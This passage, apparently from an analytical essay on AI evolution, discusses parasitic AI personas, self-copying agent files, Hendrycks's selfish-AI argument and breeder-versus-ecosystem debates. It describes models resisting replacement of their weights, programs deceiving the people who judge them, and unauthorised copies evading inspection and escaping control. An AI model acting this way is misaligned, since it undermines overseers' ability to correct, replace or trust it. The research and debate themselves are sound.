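The first row fits the definitions most easily. Users copy a seed exactly, including spelling mistakes, and its content affects whether they post it. But the seed accounts for only a little of what the persona writes, and the weights account for the rest. The persona is a joint effect of both, much as a snail's shell may be a joint effect of the snail's genes and a fluke's.

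Lopez thinks the persona is the agent and the model is mainly the material it lives in, because the same persona can move to another company's model. She may be right, but spores also move without being agents, so the move alone doesn't show that the persona is an agent.

The user's role is also disputed. One reader objected that Lopez described what users did without saying what they believed. The reader argued that people who think they have met a conscious being in trouble will naturally try to help it, which may be misguided altruism rather than infection. The reader compared the essay to an account of Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Someone else replied that the claims would spread whether or not they were true. The first reader answered that one still has to know which features of a text make people pass it on.

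That answer seems right, and it is compatible with treating the text as a replicator. To predict which seeds spread, one has to know what their readers hope and believe, just as a biologist has to know what birds can see to predict which moths survive.

### What the parasite comparison predicts

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), a follow-up essay, considers what to expect if the comparison with parasites holds. It starts from the second row of the table, where the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona's apparent kindness is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the pattern does. Expressing distress, even sincerely, might help a persona spread.

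A parasite that takes more from its host can produce more offspring, but if it kills the host too soon, few of the offspring will reach a new host. How harmful parasites evolve to be depends on how they spread between hosts.

| Route | How long the pattern needs a functioning user | Harm that selection should tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Weeks or months | Little |
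| Posts to other people | Long enough to post | More |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Until the text is online | A great deal |
| Messages between AI systems | Not at all | No limit from this source |

The essay makes four predictions:

1. Within a year or so, distinct strains will appear, each suited to a different route or audience.
2. Features that help a persona spread, such as a wish to continue, will persist, while decorations such as spirals will change.
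3. If companies block the personas, harder-to-detect versions will appear within months.
4. Cases will divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

It also includes two tests of its argument. If the personas still look uniform in late 2026, with the same style and the same kinds of user, that is evidence against strong selection. If single personas spread by several routes at once, the parasite comparison is less useful.

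According to the essay, differences may take longer to show if few people are affected, and a rough calculation supports this. If a persona takes two weeks to give rise to new ones, there are 26 generations a year. A variant that started as 1 per cent of all personas and had a 10 per cent advantage per generation would make up only about 11 per cent after a year. Clear strains by late 2026 would require larger advantages or much faster spread.

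Parasites also can't plan. One reader pointed out that an AI could improve a message by working out what its audience would like, without waiting for selection. The essay's author replied that human culture combines both processes, since people adopted useful ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked. Firms raise the same uncertainty about whether planning or selection produced a change, because their managers also plan.

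### After GPT-4o

The rival explanation is that GPT-4o's weights produced the pattern anew each time, and that the seeds and spores did little to cause it. One reader of *Persona Parasitology* argues that vaguely spiritual talk appeals strongly to some people, so training that rewards a model for pleasing its users would teach it to talk that way whenever a conversation allowed.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and many users grieved as if for a friend or lover. They campaigned for its return, and the company brought it back within days. Lopez saw less activity that month, though new cases still appeared. OpenAI later withdrew the model again, which provided a rough test. The seeds and spores were still online, so if they could produce personas by themselves, new ones should have kept appearing on other models.

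Apparently few did. The reader who blames the weights says that new cases stopped forming at scale. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk had the impression that it was getting between a third and a half as many posts of this kind as before. Someone who had followed individual cases found that only about half were still active in December 2025. None of this is a proper count, and some users would have lost interest anyway.

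Even a sharp fall in cases after GPT-4o was withdrawn would not show that the texts did nothing. Suppose that GPT-4o produced 100 personas without any seed, and that each persona led, through its user's posts, to an average of 0.8 new ones. The 100 would lead to 80 more, then 64, and so on, for a total of 400, so text would account for four-fifths of all cases. Once GPT-4o was gone, the number of new personas would fall by a fifth each round, to about a tenth of its starting level after ten rounds. The text could therefore be a replicator that is copied too rarely to persist without new spontaneous cases.

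The essay's test for late 2026 has a similar weakness. The remaining personas could look alike because selection was weak, there were too few generations, or the models' weights produced them all.

### Ideas that pass between agents

Experiments give better evidence on copying, because researchers can see every message. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. In one set-up, six agents shared a software project, and one began with an idea to promote, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. In another, agents met briefly along a chain and kept their files but not their memory of each conversation.

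Ideas often kept spreading along the chain while their content faded. A message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights, and one about American dominance became a note about the kind of computer system the agents ran on. The agents had retold the messages in their own words, often shifting them towards something the models accepted more readily. This looks very much like the reconstruction that Sperber and Atran describe in people. When agents copied a text word for word, its content lasted much better.

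The researchers developed their texts over several rounds of selection, and similar themes, including consciousness, persistence and resonance, kept appearing whatever the idea was. That fits the view that models supply much of a spiral persona. But a language model proposed the changes in each round, so some of the themes may reflect its tendencies.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and that susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The researchers consider the risk real but limited for now.

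### Agents that consist mostly of files

In some systems, a few files are nearly all that distinguishes one agent from another. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, lets a language model work for its user over long periods. The files that distinguish an OpenClaw agent hold its character and standing instructions and total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, 20 million times as much.

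Such an agent can reproduce without copying a model. If the agent or its owner copies the files to another computer and starts OpenClaw there, the result is two agents with the same character and instructions. Both can send their text to the same company's model and act on the replies. The files rely on the model as a virus relies on a cell, so they are another scaffolded reproducer.

In March 2026 this was a warning about a possible outbreak, not a report of one. An agent that spread without supervision would still need a computer, access to a model and probably money, so hosting companies, model providers and financial services could each try to stop it. An agent that used a freely published model would be harder to stop, because no company could cut off its access to the model. The likely harms include scams, spam and wasted computing, and are closer to those of computer viruses than to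 those of an advanced model that escapes with its own weights.

The roles are easier to assign here than for spiral personas. The files are the replicator, because a changed line in one agent's files will also be in its copy's files. The running agent is the interactor, because what it does affects whether anyone keeps or copies it. The model's weights are part of the machinery that the agent and its copy share. They affect what the files do, so the same instructions might make one model cautious and have little effect on another.

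Unlike an animal's genes, though, the files change as the agent works. If an agent spends a month taking notes on its owner's preferences and then copies itself, the copy starts with those notes. An agent can also take passages from another agent's files, so lines of descent may merge. As with firms' routines, too much editing could undo what selection had achieved, but nobody has shown how often that would happen.

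### Which part is the AI?

Researchers who write about such agents disagree about which part to treat as the self that reproduces. Some object that calling the files a "personality" confuses a persona with a scaffolded system, a model together with its tools, instructions and memory. Defenders of the description reply that most of the system doesn't need to be copied, since anyone can download the program and use the model. Others point out that much of a model's character comes from training. The files cannot carry that part, so an agent that switches models may lose some of its character.

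| Candidate for the self | What a copy requires | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The weight file and a program to run it | Instructions, memories and conversations |
| The persona | A description, and a model able to play the part | Whatever the description leaves out |
| The instance | The same weights and the whole conversation so far | Almost nothing at first, but the copies may then diverge |
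| The scaffolded system | The agent's files, the program and a model | Traits that came from a different model's training |

The third row is possible because, in an ordinary language model, the weights and the text so far determine the internal state from which the model generates its next word. Running the same conversation through the same weights rebuilds that state, apart from small rounding differences. An instance is therefore much easier to copy than a person, whose memories don't exist as a transcript.

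An AI could also identify with a whole line of related models, or with all the instances of one model together. What it identifies with may affect how it behaves. A model that treats its weights as itself has a reason to resist their replacement, whereas one that identifies with a persona might try to get the persona's text into a successor's training data. In one set of experiments, telling a model which of these it was changed its behaviour about as much as giving it different goals.

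However, selection does not depend on what an AI takes itself to be, because a seed can spread without any view of itself. The number of survivors does depend on whether we count texts, instances or personas. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a user with a spore could try to continue the persona on another model. The spore survived, but the old instance stopped. Whether the persona survived depends on how closely the new character resembled the old one, which nobody seems to have measured.

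## Commercial AI models: weights, deployed copies and firms

Companies regularly train an AI model, run thousands of copies, adjust it and then replace it. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was unusual only because OpenAI restored the model in response to users' protests. GPT-4o's behaviour had affected how many copies were running, which made it roughly an active replicator in Dawkins's sense. To decide whether commercial models in general evolve by selection, we need to know what passes from one model to the next, and what succeeds or fails.

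### What passes from one model to the next

The weights are the obvious replicator, since a computer copies the file exactly, including any changes made to it. But when engineers build a company's next model, they sometimes train the existing weights further and sometimes start again from random ones, in which case none of the old weights pass directly to the new model.

When developers train a model from scratch, they can still carry over the recipe, meaning the network's design, the training data, and the stages and settings of training. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts this reuse of designs and data that worked before as a kind of inheritance. A whole recipe hardly ever recurs, because engineers keep changing it and borrowing parts from rivals, so it is about as short-lived as Socrates's genotype. A single technique, such as a way of filtering web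 pages, may last through many models, which makes it a better unit of selection by Williams's standard.

| Candidate | What copies it | How accurately | Which models inherit a change | How its effects alter its copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file-copying program | Exactly | Copies, and models trained further from them | People keep or drop the model because of its behaviour |
| Code | A file-copying program | Exactly, until engineers edit it | Any model that uses the new version | Faster or cheaper code attracts users |
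| Recipe and data | Engineers, documents and staff who change employer | Data exactly, know-how roughly | Models trained later, even from scratch | Developers reuse what seemed to work |
| Patterns inside the weights | The weight file, or training that produces them anew | Exactly in a copied file, loosely otherwise | Copies, and often models trained further | Only through the model's behaviour |

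The last row is the hardest to judge. Separately trained language models often develop similar internal machinery, such as parts that recognise a repeated phrase and continue it as before. Similar training on similar text could produce this similarity independently, just as a tax law can make two cafés record their takings in the same way, so it isn't evidence of copying. A pattern counts as a replicator only if a peculiarity of one model's version appears in another model because the first model had it.

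### Instances, products and firms

Running copies of the same model do not differ in anything they can pass on. One instance may write an excellent program while another fails, but they have the same weights, and the difference comes from their tasks and from chance. Selection between them therefore has no effect on later copies, just as the death of a stick insect that has lost a leg does not change how many legs later generations have. This changes if the company trains its next version on the more successful conversations, or if it gives two versions to different users and keeps the one they prefer. In the second case, selection is between versions, not single instances.

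For most commercial models, the product seems to fit the role of interactor best. Users choose a package of weights, instructions, price and appearance, and if enough of them choose it, the company runs more copies and funds successors. The firm is also an interactor, as it is in economics, because its unpublished weights and much of its know-how may be lost if it goes bankrupt.

A mediocre model may spread because the firm that owns it also makes the phone or office software that people already use. Hendrycks gives the older example of Internet Explorer, which benefited from Microsoft's monopoly because some sites required it and users couldn't remove it. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the browser without much selection *for* its qualities. Anyone who wants to explain a model's spread by its weights has to rule out explanations of this kind.

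### Two million models and their families

Commercial companies seldom publish how their models are related. More of this information is public on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models. Many of the models there are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained published weights further for a particular purpose, and the uploader can name the parent model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models and used the named parents to reconstruct family trees.

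One family tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children. Thirteen are quantised, meaning they store the same weights less precisely to run on smaller machines, and five are fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing their tags, which record things like licence, language and task, and their "model cards", the pages of documentation that most models have. They treated this text as the models' DNA and scored how many terms two models shared, giving more weight to rare terms. They left out quantised models, which rarely have offspring, and merged models, which combine the weights of several parents and so don't fit on a family tree.

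Models in the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child. All six of the researchers' measures showed the same general pattern.

Random copying errors would produce the opposite result. Suppose each child independently has a probability *m* of changing some trait, so it matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. If changes go in all directions, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which has probability (1 − *m*)². If every change is to the same new value, siblings also match when both have changed, which adds *m*². Siblings are then more alike than parent and child whenever *m* is above one-half. With *m* at 0.8, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time and its sibling 68 per cent.

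Some of the changes go mostly in one direction. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 links between parent and child models, and 84 per cent of those changes fit a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only English. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards with a phrase showing that software wrote the card.

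A uniform 15 per cent rate across families could not produce the sibling result by itself. Most of the effect must come from other tags that nearly all children change, or from families whose children change together. Fine-tuning software that fills in the same tags every time would produce this effect.

The tags are also separate from the weights. The uploader types a licence into a form and can change it without changing the model. If we compared the weights themselves, I would expect the ordinary pattern to return, with each fine-tuned model closer to its parent than to its siblings, unless the siblings had received very similar training. Laufer and colleagues say that future work could look at the weights, and they warn that changes to the website may have affected what people report.

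The drift in licences is not evidence of selection either. Laufer and colleagues plausibly suggest that it reflects pressures from the market and from habits of open development, but developers could relabel models in this way even if every licence led to the same number of children. To detect selection, researchers would have to check whether models with permissive licences have more children than similar models without them.

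### Inheritance through answers

Besides copying weights, developers can pass traits from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models made this way. It took the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and trained them further on worked answers from its own much larger model, R1. Each of the six therefore got its starting weights from one company and its style of reasoning from another.

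Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, although owls never appeared in the lists. This is a good case of inheritance by Dawkins's test, because the researchers changed the teacher and found the same change in the student. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that some traits pass through answers only between models whose weights are already related.

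Knowledge passes inaccurately from one model to another when the second is trained on the first's samples. Hintze's child model lost most of its parent's knowledge this way. Starting from trained weights, as DeepSeek did, avoids much of that loss.

A company that keeps a model's weights secret still does not fully control the model's reproduction, because anyone who can collect enough of the model's answers can train an unauthorised descendant on them.

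### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in his 2023 paper that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Models will vary because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different uses. There will be retention, which he says "does not require reproduction", as long as each generation copies, learns from or is otherwise influenced by the one before. People will also adopt and imitate some systems more than others.

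The argument so far is persuasive. It depends on later systems resembling the particular systems they came from, and reused weights, reused training recipes and distillation all make that likely.

Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning systems that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Other companies then copy the looser rule or lose business. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to be so short that changes that take biological evolution thousands of years could happen within one year.

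Lewontin's conditions do not say which way a population will change, though. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, named after the American George Price, which separates two causes of change in the average of any trait *z*:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

Here *f* is a system's fitness, *f̄* is the average fitness, and *z*′ is the trait in its successors. The first term, a covariance, measures selection. The second term measures how much successors differ from their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness.

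Suppose two models have equal market shares and score 80 and 40 for caution, and the less cautious one gets twice as much investment in successors. Selection lowers the average score from 60 to 53.3. If engineers also make every successor 10 points more cautious than its parent, the average rises to 63.3 instead. All of Lewontin's conditions hold and selection favours recklessness, yet the population becomes more cautious. The main disagreement is whether engineers would keep making successors more cautious under competitive pressure.

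### Domesticated models

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but think this tells us little about what AIs will be like. They argue that AI scores poorly on Godfrey-Smith's measures for separating central cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. Developers share improvements across lineages, as companies do, so lines of descent become tangled. New designs may arrive in large leaps, whereas natural selection mostly takes small steps. Above all, engineers know roughly what effect a change will have, and they choose which systems survive.

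Their alternative model is animal breeding. A population is usually considered domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders have mostly favoured meekness and obedience. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced.

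Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. His conditions cover selection of any kind, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and other cases in which nobody is choosing. This seems to me the strongest point in their paper. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. It is unimportant for Lewontin's conditions, but it matters a lot for predicting what selection will produce.

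They are careful not to equate domesticated with safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill.

They also think the gene's-eye view adds little to domesticated evolution. We already know why people like floppy ears, so we learn little from describing the genes of cocker spaniels, accurately enough, as manipulating people into breeding more of them by making them cute. The GPT-4o episode is a slightly better case for the replicator's point of view, because the model's effect on its users brought it back after OpenAI, its breeder, had decided to end the line. But the decision to bring it back was also OpenAI's.

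Hugging Face is a less clear case because no company controls the whole population of models, and anyone can make descendants of a published one. Still, a person normally decides to make each descendant, so the site has many thousands of breeders who share no common standard.

The argument is weakest where AIs might deceive the people selecting them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. They do accept that AIs copying themselves without supervision, or "going feral", could be very dangerous.

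### Breeders and ecosystems

In *PNAS* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels made a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's but drew a more worrying conclusion. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They say that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems.

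*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that the breeder's position is unstable for two reasons. One is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 unauthorised programs are running, ten of which are good at hiding. In each round, inspectors delete 90 per cent of the ordinary programs and half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then quadruple by copying themselves. The total falls to about 4,000, then 1,600, 700 and 400, so the policy appears to work at first, but the number of hidden programs doubles each round. By the fifth round they outnumber ordinary ones by about three to one, and from then on the total rises.

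That calculation assumes programs that already copy themselves outside anyone's control. It applies much less to a company that decides which weights to run on its own machines, where a failed inspection might let a bad model through without giving it any ability to copy itself.

Their other reason does apply to companies. Farmers select animals for milk, meat or wool, none of which helps an animal escape. AI companies select for intelligence, which might help a model escape. So a company could gradually lose control of its models just by making them more intelligent. I find this the more persuasive of the two reasons, though it depends on how closely intelligence is linked to the ability to escape. More intelligent models might also follow instructions more reliably, which would partly offset the effect.

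The paper led to an exchange in the same journal. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought that the paper overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. Their argument concerns what to do under uncertainty and does not help settle how near the danger is.

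Rana and Singh (2026), in a letter titled *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, like the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it without something to measure. They want assessments to cover both the model and the whole system of agents around it. Regulators could measure what proportion of new copies start without a person's decision, and whether those copies leave more copies than the rest.

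### When AIs design their successors

Selection could also act on AIs that design other AIs while people keep control of the computers. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). In the model, each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and people decide how much computing its successors get. That amount is the program's fitness.

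Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible, so biological models let a population move back and forth among genotypes. Harris instead uses an endlessly branching tree. Each program is a point on the tree, branches lead from it to its possible successors, and a line of descent never returns to an earlier point.

In this model, a program's immediate fitness matters less than the fitness of its descendants. For example, suppose one program has fitness 2 but its descendants all have fitness 1, while a rival has fitness 1 but its descendants all have fitness 1.5. After one generation the first program has twice as many descendants as the rival, but by the third generation the rival has more. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's line of descendants its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for the first program and 1.5 for the rival.

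Fitness need not rise. If every program designs a worse successor, the population gets steadily worse, and selection can't prevent this because there are no better programs to select. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever makes copies of itself. He proves that, under these assumptions, average fitness converges to the highest value that any program descended from the starting one can reach or approach.

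The table shows how this works when each redesign halves fitness and a tenth of every program's successors are locked copies.

| Generation | Average fitness, no locked copies | Average fitness, with locked copies | Share that are locked copies of the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 80% |
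| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 93% |

Copies of the first program take over because every other program is worse. Harris proves that locked copies always take over in the long run if fitness is limited, much as copies that had stopped mutating did in some of Hintze's populations. Weight files make locking easy because a company can keep running the old file.

"Fitness" here means only the amount of computing people give a program, and they may give it for bad reasons. In a further version of the model, fitness is the sum of a program's real ability and its success in deceiving the people who judge it. If the two vary independently, selection maximises both. Suppose ability can bring a program at most 10 units of computing and deception at most 5. Fitness in the population then approaches 15, and a program with perfect ability and no deception makes up a steadily smaller share of the population.

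This partly answers Boudry and Friederich's question of why deception should build up. A program only needs to start with a tendency to make a better impression than it deserves, not with a selfish motive. But the model assumes that the judges never learn. If they caught deceptive programs and cut their allowance, selection would work against deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests. Programs might still exploit these, but not by impressing an evaluator.

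Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate or react to one another, and two designs can't merge. The last assumption is a poor fit for commercial AI, because distillation, merged weights and borrowed techniques all combine separate lines of descent. The result about deception may well hold in a more realistic model, but the proof doesn't cover one.

### Humans and AI as one individual

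Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, asks whether AI could become part of a new kind of individual. New individuals have evolved before when things that used to reproduce separately joined together. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from a merger of two microbes. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) considers cases in which one part originates inside the lineage it later joins, as AI originates from human activity.

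Most things that a lineage produces remain part of it or serve it, as duplicated genes and human tools do. Occasionally one breaks away. Some cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils pass from animal to animal and have become evolving lineages of their own. Rainey's question is whether a product of a lineage could instead become part of what reproduces, and he describes three routes for AI:

- Persistent AI systems that do not reproduce could organise human life in ways that make selection act on groups of people.
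- AI lineages that do replicate could form partnerships with humans, like the microbes that merged.
- AI could pass from parents to children as part of how people develop.

Only the last two could produce a human–AI lineage that evolves as a unit. The first changes how selection acts on people, but the human–AI combination has no offspring. Rainey puts today's large language models in the first class because they do not reproduce independently. Companies retrain and update them, which he compares to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits.

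That classification is right for a service such as ChatGPT, which has lasted through many models. It is less obviously right for the weights, which companies copy all the time. Whether the AI in the first route replicates therefore depends on whether "the AI" means the service or the weights, although its effects on people would be the same either way.

The third route has a timing problem. Suppose parents gave each child a copy of the family's AI assistant, with its memories and habits, and families with better assistants raised more children. The assistants would then be part of what families inherit. But if the company replaced the underlying model every year, each assistant would go through about 25 versions in a human generation, and differences between families could vanish long before the children had children of their own. The memories might last longer than the model. The Max Planck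 Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, which describes earlier work by Rainey and Michael Hochberg on the same theme, rightly calls the idea speculative.

### Which claims need a replicator

Hendrycks's basic claim, that selection can act on AI, requires only heritable differences in success. It would hold even if no two models shared any weights, as long as successful systems influenced later ones more than unsuccessful systems did. The breeders' argument about intelligence and control also requires only this, as does Boudry and Friederich's reply, which is about who does the selecting.

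Harris's convergence result requires locked copies that keep the original's fitness forever, so these copies must be replicators in nearly the full sense that Williams and Dawkins had in mind. His warning that fitness may fall applies when there are no locked copies.

The choice matters most for proposals to control AI evolution. Müller and colleagues want people to "gate replication" and to treat variants of a model as genetic material. If a worrying trait passes on through weights, guarding the weight files would be a sensible way to gate replication. If it passes on through training data, a company could delete every copy of a bad model and still find the trait in its next one. If it passes on through a model's answers, the descendants may belong to another company. Finding out which of these happens requires experiments like the one Cloud and colleagues ran, in which researchers change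 one feature of a model and look for it in the model's descendants.
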